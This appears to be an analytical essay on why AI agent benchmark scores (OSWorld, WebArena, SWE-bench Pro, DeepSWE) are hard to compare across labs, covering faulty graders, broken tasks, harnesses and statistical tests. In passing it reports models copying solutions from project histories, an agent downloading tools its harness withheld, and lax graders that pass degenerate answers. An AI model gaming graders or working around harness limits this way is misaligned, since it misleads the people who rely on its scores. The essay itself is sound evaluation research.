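A useful figure for buyers is the cost per solved task, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On CursorBench, a coding test, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Fable 5 at 70.5% for $17.32 per task and Claude Opus 5 at 70% for $8.23. That works out to about $24.57 per solved task for Fable and $11.76 for Opus. The calculation assumes that failures cost nothing beyond the attempt. This is reasonable if the user's own tests catch the failures, but much less so if an agent has sent the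 wrong email.

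## Changing tasks and unreliable graders

Two labs can give the same model the same harness and resources and still publish different scores, because their tasks differ or the grader makes mistakes. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 83.4% on the current version of OSWorld and 75.7% on a newer test called OSWorld-Pro. On OSWorld 2.0, its published results at maximum reasoning effort range from 31% to 44% of tasks completed.

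### The versions of OSWorld

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, its makers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks in four rounds. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. Around ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

The revised tasks replaced the old ones at the same download address. Most people kept using the old name, so a score labelled "OSWorld" may come from either version.

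Some of the repairs changed what counts as success. One task asks the agent to join two CSV files (plain-text tables) without specifying what to do with the second header row, and the grader now accepts any sensible way of handling that row. Another asks the agent to change a code editor's background. The designers had marked it as impossible because they had not thought of using an extension, so an agent scored zero for finding the extension and a point for giving up.

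XLANG Lab says its update mostly changed the graders and reworded instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI says the update changed most of the instructions. It also found that the lab has since edited about another 10% of them, or roughly 36 of the 361 tasks. If an agent failed all 36 before the edits and solved 80% of them afterwards, its score would rise by 8 points without any change to the agent. The real effect is probably much smaller, because agents could presumably solve many of these tasks before the edits.

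The human score has the same problem. Xie and colleagues measured 72.36% on the 2024 tasks, but people still compare that figure with scores on the revised tasks. XLANG Lab did so itself in July 2025, when it divided the best agent's 60.76% by 72% and concluded that agents had reached 84.4% of human capability. If the repairs removed tasks that people had failed through no fault of their own, people would now score higher than 72%.

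Some testers also use their own versions of the tasks. According to XLANG Lab, people who find a faulty task have little reason to report it, and some modify tasks "to achieve higher scores". The lab doesn't name them or say how often this happens. A tester may have good reasons to repair a broken task, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell a repair from a change that makes the task easier.

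*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces a separate benchmark of 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. OSWorld 2.0 already has two releases, from June and August 2026.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes another separate benchmark, whose tasks use 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld.

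### What the flaws in OSWorld do to a comparison

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, of several kinds. In one task, the agent has to calculate a middle price. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculates 25.27, so an agent that calculates the price correctly always fails. This error lowers the highest score an honest agent can reach, but it affects all honest agents equally. A grader can also be too lax. In another task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10% passes.

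These errors matter more as scores approach 100%. Yutori's copy of the official results lists a best score of 90.2%, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The leading agent fails about 35 tasks, nearly as many as Epoch AI considered faulty. They may not be the same tasks, and XLANG Lab may have fixed some since the review. But a lead of two or three points is only about ten tasks, and could depend on which agent's output happens to fit what the flawed graders accept.

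Another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, so scores can differ depending on when and where the test is run. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor for the next weekend. The script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task impossible. Some sites block visitors from certain countries or require a CAPTCHA, so two labs could get different results even on the same day. If a quarter of these tasks were broken during one lab's test and working during another's, the scores could differ by up to 2.5 points.

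Another problem is that agents can use a command line or scripts in place of much of the mouse work in about 45% of the tasks. Suppose one agent solves all of these tasks and 27% of the rest, while another solves 60% of both groups. Both score about 60%, but the second agent solves more than twice as many of the tasks that require a mouse. Leaving a code tool out of the harness doesn't fully prevent agents from working around the mouse. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download packages for editing spreadsheets anyway.

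Ambiguous instructions, like the one about duplicating slides, also affect scores. In another task, the agent must align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The second was the intended answer, but Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair.

### Errors in both directions

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) measures how often graders are wrong. Experts reviewed 1,302 recorded runs from five web benchmarks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own scripts and of 12 LLM judges. On WebArena, the same runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet received three very different scores:

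| Grader | Success rate |
|---|---|
| WebArena's script | 30.8% |
| People | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.1% |

These percentages correspond to 24, 43 and 50 successes in 78 runs. The script must have failed at least 19 of the 43 runs that people passed, and GPT-4o must have passed at least seven of the 35 that people failed. A company using GPT-4o as the grader would have reported more than twice the success rate of a company using the script, for the same work.

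The effect of a grader's errors on a score is

measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the true success rate, a is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and b is the share of failed runs that it passes. If a and b are the same for two agents, the measured gap between them is

(p₁ − p₂) × (a − b)

If WebArena's script never passed a failed run, *a*, the share of successful runs it passes, would be 24/43, or 0.56, and a true gap of 20 points between two agents would appear as 11 points. The better agent would still rank first, but the order can change when the script rejects one agent's correct answers more often than the other's, for example because that agent writes in full sentences. In *AgentRewardBench*, the choice of grader changed the order of GPT-4o and a Qwen model.

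*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Share of wrong verdicts |
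|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, an agent correctly listed the five posts in a book forum that recommended a single book, but the grading script marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level, but the virtual machine has no battery. AssistantBench's tasks run on the open web, where agents encountered broken search engines and CAPTCHAs.

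The OSWorld runs used the repaired version, so two months of repairs had not removed all the errors. If a grader is wrong about 8 of every 57 runs it marks as failures, an agent that scores 60% should have scored about 5.6 points higher (0.40 × 8/57).

The numbers are rough. With 150 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 15.3% is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the intervals for single benchmarks are much wider. The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as success. On the 104 shared runs, one group of people marked 20.2% of the verdicts as wrong, the other group marked 13.5%, and the Claude model marked only 7.7%.

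Dong and colleagues checked only failed runs, so they could find correct work that a grader had rejected but not bad work that it had passed. The review in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, had the same limitation. The task writers read the records of GPT-6 Astra's runs to find out why it had failed, and found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. If reviewers correct only this kind of error, scores can only go up.

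A more capable automatic grader helps only partly. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the environment before it decides. The verifier passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official script had marked as failures. The script was wrong in about 18 of these cases, and the verifier was wrong in the other ten or so. LLM judges that only read the record of a run can be much more lenient. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* reports that WebVoyager's judge passed more than 45% of failed runs and WebJudge more than 22%.

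### The repair of WebArena

*WebArena Verified* describes a revision of WebArena that keeps the copied websites but changes the grading. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. The new script compares values by type instead of searching the agent's answer for a piece of text, so a missing space in a distance should no longer affect the grade. If a task requires a change to a website, the script checks the site's stored data for that change.

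Agents also have to answer in a fixed format. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the answer contains the type of operation the agent performed, a status code and any data it found. The old "N/A" answer for impossible tasks covered both items that don't exist and pages the agent had no permission to open. The new status codes separate these cases, so an agent that gives up for the wrong reason is less likely to pass.

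With one baseline agent, the revision reduced wrongful failures by about 11%. If this is a relative reduction, most of the wrongful failures remained. The effect on other agents depends on how often the old script graded them incorrectly. AWA 1.5 lost points because of spaces in its answers, so the new script would probably help it more than it would help CUA. This could easily reverse CUA's one-point lead.

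The revision also has a smaller set of difficult tasks, "WebArena Verified Hard", which reduces the cost of testing. The set had 137 tasks in the paper but has 258 in the software package that testers download, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, so the name refers to at least two different tests.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports the audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark has longer coding tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

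An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both could have missed some broken ones.

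OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- tests that require details the instruction doesn't mention, such as a particular way of writing the code;
- instructions that leave out something the tests check;
- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour;
- tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

The last fault raises scores, while the others usually lower them. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the review by AI agents found it in 4.1%.

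If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 66% by the engineers' count and 73% by the other count. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most 69 of these passes, so the model passed at least 36 tasks despite misleading instructions or overly strict tests. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original code or copied it. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

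The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Excluding tasks with weak tests, OpenAI's two counts are roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

Broken tasks affect models differently. A model that tends to choose the same names as the original programmers, or has seen their code, will pass more of the overly strict tests. A model that stops at the first version that runs will benefit more from weak tests. Two models that program equally well can therefore score several points apart on SWE-bench Pro.

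### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

An accurate grader can still produce two very different scores. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into checkpoints, about 27 on average. The full score is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit per task. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. To do this, it has to read the company's policy, collect receipts from email and a bank's website, find an employee number in an old report, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. If it gets only the employee number wrong, it might earn over 90% in partial credit but nothing towards the full score.

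The table below gives results from *OSWORLD 2.0* for runs with a limit of 500 steps. The last column shows how far the agents got on the tasks they did not complete. It follows from

partial score = full score + (1 − full score) × average credit on unfinished tasks

| Agent | Full score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
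| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

The choice of score changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in partial credit, but its full score, the share of tasks completed, is five percentage points lower. Reasoning effort can also affect the two scores differently. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its *OSWorld 2.0* page at 33.9% partial credit with medium effort and 41.5% with maximum effort. The full score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

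Someone who wants an agent to submit an expense claim unsupervised should look at the full score. The partial score is more useful for comparing weak agents, because it separates an agent that nearly finishes from one that never starts. But it doesn't show how much work is left for a person, who may need longer to find one wrong number than to fill in the whole form.

Scripts do most of the grading, but a language model awards 11.53% of the points, for example by judging whether an email suits its purpose. Testers use different models for this: the paper used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 for several later results. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the same Qwen model was the agent, the grader and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. The grading model can affect the partial score only through its share of the points, but it can decide the full score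 of any task where it controls even one checkpoint.

### The newest OSWorld 2.0 results

Public trackers use different scores. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts only full scores, while Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* rank agents by partial credit. Snorkel AI shows both and ranks by the full score. None appears to mix the two in one ranking, but Claude Opus 4.8 has a score of 20.6% on one site and 54.8% on another.

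The trackers do mix task versions and test conditions. These are the leading results on Steel.dev's list in late November 2026 and Snorkel AI's in early December, along with a result from Anthropic that the software company Vellum reproduces:

| Model | Full score | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release with changes to tasks and grading |
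| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's list |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August release |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline part of the August release |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.6% | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline part of the August release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's list |
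| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, offline part of the August release, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's list |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |

(A dash means that the list gives no full score.)

Claude Opus 5 appears four times, with partial scores from 68.3% to 77.7%. Both of Snorkel AI's entries are for maximum effort with several actions per step, and Snorkel AI does not explain in its table why their full scores differ by 13 points. The two task releases are a likely cause. Anthropic's partial score for the model also rose from 70.6% to 75.4% between results that differ in their tasks and possibly in other ways.

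These differences are about as large as the gaps between companies. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5.3 points in partial credit, but OpenAI tested only on the offline tasks, and Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. Steel.dev warns readers about both companies' test conditions. The models' full scores can't be compared from these lists, which give none for GPT-6 Astra.

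## How to compare scores from different labs

Four companies released new models around the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected their announced scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, and warned that they did not come from one controlled experiment. Meta appeared to lead in coding, with 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4%.

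### Where the September scores came from

DeepSWE should be one of the easier benchmarks for comparing scores from different labs. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and the solutions never went into the projects' code, which limits contamination. A hand-written program grades each task by checking how the finished code behaves. Datacurve also has a public leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, attempts each task four times and has no internet access.

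The launch scores come from the companies' own tests. This is what their announcements and Anthropic's system card disclose:

| | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.4% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Who ran the test | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Harness | not named | not named | not named |
| Reasoning effort | maximum | whichever scored highest | maximum |
| Attempts per task | not given | not given | five, averaged |
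| Task version | v1.1 | v1.1 | v1.1 |
| Grader | DeepSWE's test programs | DeepSWE's test programs | DeepSWE's test programs |

Marie reports that Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, so Meta probably used mini-SWE-agent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, while OpenAI lists them at 72.7% and 73.7%. These look like the same results, with Meta's rounded to whole numbers.

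Customers could not use the version of Muse Spark that scored 75.4%. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says that maximum reasoning would come after more safety testing. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that the model was still absent from DeepSWE's public leaderboard two days after launch.

### Which differences a reader can correct for

The task version needs no correction, and readers can roughly estimate the effect of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort and at "xhigh", the setting customers could use. The model's score was 86% at maximum effort and 85% at xhigh on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 52% and 47% respectively on a banking test. The 75.4% may therefore be a few points too high for the product on sale that week.

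OpenAI's practice of reporting the best score at any effort may also have raised Astra's score a little by luck.

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, which may have lowered its DeepSWE score. On FrontierCode, another coding test, Anthropic found that the model did best at medium effort. At higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, which FrontierCode counts as failures. The system card has no DeepSWE score at a lower effort, so readers can't tell whether the same thing happened there.

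The grader may also have wrongly failed some models more often than others. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found valid solutions among them. In some, for example, the model had added checks that reject bad input, which the hidden tests were not written to handle. Fable 5.1 also scored below its predecessor on DeepSWE (67.4% against 69.9%) despite beating it by almost 14 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is consistent with unequal grading. But Anthropic gives no count of the wrongly failed solutions, and nobody has published a similar review of the other models' failures, so it would not be fair to add points to Fable 5.1's score alone.

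A model's score can include tasks that another model helped complete. When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model can take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this fallback, and 79.0% if every task that needed it counts as a failure. Readers can correct for the fallback only if the tester reports how often it was used.

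There is no correction for an unnamed harness, because its effect varies too much between models.

### Comparing models within one table

Scores from a single table are usually safer to compare than scores from two. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, shows how badly mixing can go wrong:

| Model | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 49.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% |
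| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 23 to 29 points higher in Meta's table than in OpenAI's, so the two sets of scores can't come from the same test conditions. Muse Spark's score in Meta's table is 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's, but that gap may come from the test conditions rather than the models.

The models that appear in both tables can serve as a common reference. Muse Spark leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.9 points in Meta's table, and GPT-6 Astra leads Sol by 23.3 points in OpenAI's, so Astra is about 20 points ahead of Muse Spark. With Opus 5 as the reference, Astra is about 15 points ahead. Both estimates assume that a change in test conditions shifts every model's score by the same amount, which is only roughly true here.

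This method works only if each company tested the reference model the same way it tested its own model. Launch tables often copy rivals' scores from elsewhere. The Opus 5 score in OpenAI's table is identical to Anthropic's, so OpenAI may have copied it, and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the better reference. The method can't settle the DeepSWE comparison, because the rivals' scores in Meta's table come from Datacurve's leaderboard rather than from Meta's own tests.

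Scores that one lab copies from another can also change after a launch. Marie found that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeated four of Anthropic's numbers, including 42.0% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's page now lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, the score on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows a better comparison between two of the three models. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic names its harness (Claude Code), and its results for older models are close to the public leaderboard's, which used the same harness. Anthropic got 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. Two testers can evidently get similar results when they use similar setups.

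Muse Spark is missing from this comparison because Meta used the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Muse Spark tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 37.3% on version 4.0, so it is hard to infer from Muse Spark's 88.8% how the model would compare with Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8%.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two agents score p₁ and p₂ with one attempt at each of n tasks, and the runs are independent. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

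z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the gap passes the 95% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large less than 5% of the time. For two scores near 80% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, the smallest gap that passes is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/361) = 0.058

or 5.8 points, which is 21 tasks. Benchmarks with fewer tasks require larger gaps:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scores near | Gap needed |
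|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 5.0 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 80% | 5.8 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 75% | 11.3 points |
| OSWorld 2.0, full score | 108 | 40% | 13.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 55% | 17.0 points |

Muse Spark leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points on DeepSWE, or one and a half tasks, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant under any reasonable test.

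The 8-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is harder to judge. It is below the 11.3-point threshold, but that threshold is for single attempts, and averaging several attempts reduces the effect of luck. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, an outside test of another model, reproduces leaderboard results with 95% margins of 4 or 5 points for the leading models. These margins reflect variation between runs. If Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 each have a margin of 4 points, the margin for the gap between them is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The gap is larger than that, so Meta's setup would probably beat Anthropic's again on the same 113 tasks. A win on 113 new tasks is less certain, and the test can't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from their harnesses.

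Published error bars don't always measure the same source of variation. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is roughly what you get by treating Fable 5.1's 990 attempts as independent, although they cover only 66 tasks. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic gives 3.5 to 4.5 points and says that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. The larger figure is more useful for predicting how a model would do on other work.

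A long table of results will also contain some lucky wins. Meta's table has 20 comparisons between Muse Spark 1.3 and its two rivals. If the models were equally good at everything, on average one of the 20 would still show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level.

### Comparing results task by task

The test above ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for every agent and others are too hard for all of them, and neither kind shows which agent is better. A more sensitive test uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If b is the number that only agent A solved and c the number that only agent B solved, then

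z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This is McNemar's test. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss, with an even chance of favouring A if the agents are equally good.

Suppose A solves 289 of OSWorld's 361 tasks (80.1%) and B solves 275 (76.2%). The gap is 3.9 points, too small for the independent test. But if A solved 31 tasks that B failed, and B solved 17 that A failed, then

z = (31 − 17) / √48 = 2.02

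and the gap passes. The improvement depends on how often the agents disagree. Two independent agents with scores of 80% would disagree on 32% of tasks, and the smallest gap to pass would again be 5.8 points. In this example they disagree on only 13%, which lowers it to about 3.8.

The total scores aren't enough to work out b and c. With 289 and 275 successes, b and c could be as low as 14 and 0, which gives a z of 3.7, or as high as 86 and 72, which gives a z of 1.1. The same two published scores can therefore be strong evidence of a difference or almost none, and only the results for each task show which.

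When a lab makes several attempts per task, a tester can calculate two agents' success rates on each task and take the difference. The standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of tasks.

For DeepSWE, the labs would need to publish only 113 success rates for each model. This would not reveal any solutions, and it would let readers test the 8-point gap properly.

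### The dispute over the harness

Evaluators disagree about whether every model should run in the same harness. The SWE-bench team created a separate leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, because its main leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review their own work. The team considers those systems valid, but they make it hard to compare the models inside them.

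With a fixed harness, a lab can't get a higher score by writing better software around its model or spending more time on prompts. Marie points out that launch tables are often unequal in this way. The new model may get the latest harness and a long search for good settings, while competing models appear with older scores or lower reasoning effort.

But a common harness is not neutral, because labs train some models to work with particular software. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Meta's statement that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 with its coding product, Muse Code, so that the two would work best together. Testing Muse Spark 1.2 in mini-SWE-agent leaves out part of what Meta built. Meta trained version 1.3 in many harnesses, which should make it less dependent on any one.

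A minimal harness can also leave out a model's new abilities. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and later search the earlier text. DeepSWE's leaderboard counts running out of context as a failure, so a model that relies on this feature could score lower there on very long tasks than it would in Codex.

Testing every model in the same harness shows which model works better in that harness. This matters to researchers and to companies that will put a model into similar software of their own. Letting each lab choose its harness shows which complete system gets more done, which is what someone buying a coding assistant needs to know. These scores are useful to the buyer only if the lab sells the system it tested.

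The best solution is to publish two scores for each model, one from a common harness and one from the lab's own. According to Tenten, Scale AI already lists results from mini-SWE-agent and from labs' own harnesses for its SWE-Atlas benchmark. The gap between scores in the common harness estimates the difference between models, and each model's gain in its own harness shows what the lab's software adds. Publishing both roughly doubles the cost of testing. If a lab can afford only one and lists the result by model name in a table, the common harness is the better choice, because readers will take the table as a comparison of models.

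Benchmark designers can also make the choice matter less. Anthropic found that the more generous limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduced the differences between harnesses.

### Disclosure

The easiest remedy is for labs to describe their tests. A useful description would cover the harness and its limits, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the task version, the grader and the source of every rival's score.

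OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.5% on FrontierCode and Fable 5.1 at 63.6%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested changes, but it reported the model's score without that instruction. A reader who checks both companies' documents can see that Astra's 0.9-point lead may come from the prompt, but can't calculate the prompt's effect because neither company published scores both with and without the instruction.

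Labs can also disclose how they choose rivals' scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark, says that Meta generally used the more favourable of a rival's own score and Meta's reproduction of it. For coding and agent benchmarks, Meta relied mainly on rivals' own scores. This approach protects rivals from being underrated because of a careless test by Meta, but it mixes results from different setups.

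Disclosure is still uneven. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a newer Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, in first place with 79.0%. The score is self-reported, and the harness is listed as "Not recorded".

### Third-party and maintainer-run tests

An independent tester can run every model in the same way and has less reason to favour one of them. For FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks, the company Proximal ran all the models in its own harness at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32, but on DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol was about five points ahead. Fable 5.1's low place on DeepSWE therefore does not make it a weak coding model, though the reversal may come from the tasks as well as the testing.

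Such tests are slow and expensive. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a FrontierSWE task, so five attempts at each of 34 tasks could take one model 3,400 hours. Vals AI's run of Fable 5.1 on five research tasks cost $1,481.

Independent testers also have to choose a harness and settings, and their scores can differ as much as those from labs. Harvey, a legal software company, has a benchmark of legal work on which an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 on 120 held-out tasks and got 16.7%, or 20 passes. Vals AI reports 6.67%, which would be exactly 8 passes out of 120, so it may have used the same tasks. If so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and differences between the testers' setups probably caused most of it.

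Keeping up with new models is another problem. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, has the kind of table readers need, with the harness and the model in separate columns along with the cost. But the project has paused adding new models, so readers can't use it for the September releases.

The maintainers of a benchmark can also run the agents themselves, as XLANG Lab does for OSWorld. Every agent then gets the same tasks, grader and virtual machine. It can also mean that a lab doesn't have to test its competitors' models itself. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5 on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, it used the maintainers' score for Opus 5. Astra got 72.6% in partial credit and Opus 5 got 70.2%. Anthropic's own score for Opus 5 was 75.4%, but that was on the full benchmark with corrected tasks, so using it would have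 put Opus 5 ahead for reasons unrelated to the models.

Maintainers need money and staff for this work, and developers have to give them access to their agents. A maintainer may also develop a competing agent, as XLANG Lab did with OpenCUA, or set up an unfamiliar agent incorrectly. Letting the developer check the setup before the scores come out would reduce both problems.

### Secret tasks and open records

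Testing models under the same conditions doesn't prevent overfitting, but a lower score on held-out tasks, which are kept secret, than on public ones can reveal it. Anthropic measured a pass rate of 19.1% for Fable 5.1 on Harvey's public tasks, and Artificial Analysis measured 16.7% on the held-out tasks. This drop is no evidence of overfitting, because the standard error with only 120 held-out tasks is 3.4 points. The two tests also used different harnesses and effort settings, which could hide a real gap or create a false one.

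Newly written tasks are an alternative to secret ones. OpenAI wrote new tasks for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on 20 flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI says that some may be impossible, so these drops don't measure contamination. New tasks also need to be checked for solvability, and they become less useful as developers learn what is in them.

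If a benchmark is secret, outsiders can't find its faulty tasks and have to trust the organisation that runs it. Engineers and researchers found many of the errors in OSWorld and SWE-bench only because they could read the instructions and the graders.

If labs published the complete record of each run, outsiders could check Anthropic's statement that DeepSWE's tests rejected valid work, look for copied answers and see when another model took over. But the records contain solutions, which can end up in later models' training data, and a lab may not want to show competitors how its harness works.

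A benchmark's maintainers could keep the current tasks secret, publish only the ID numbers of the tasks each agent passed, and release the full records when they retire the tasks. Readers could then compare agents task by task straight away and check the grading later.
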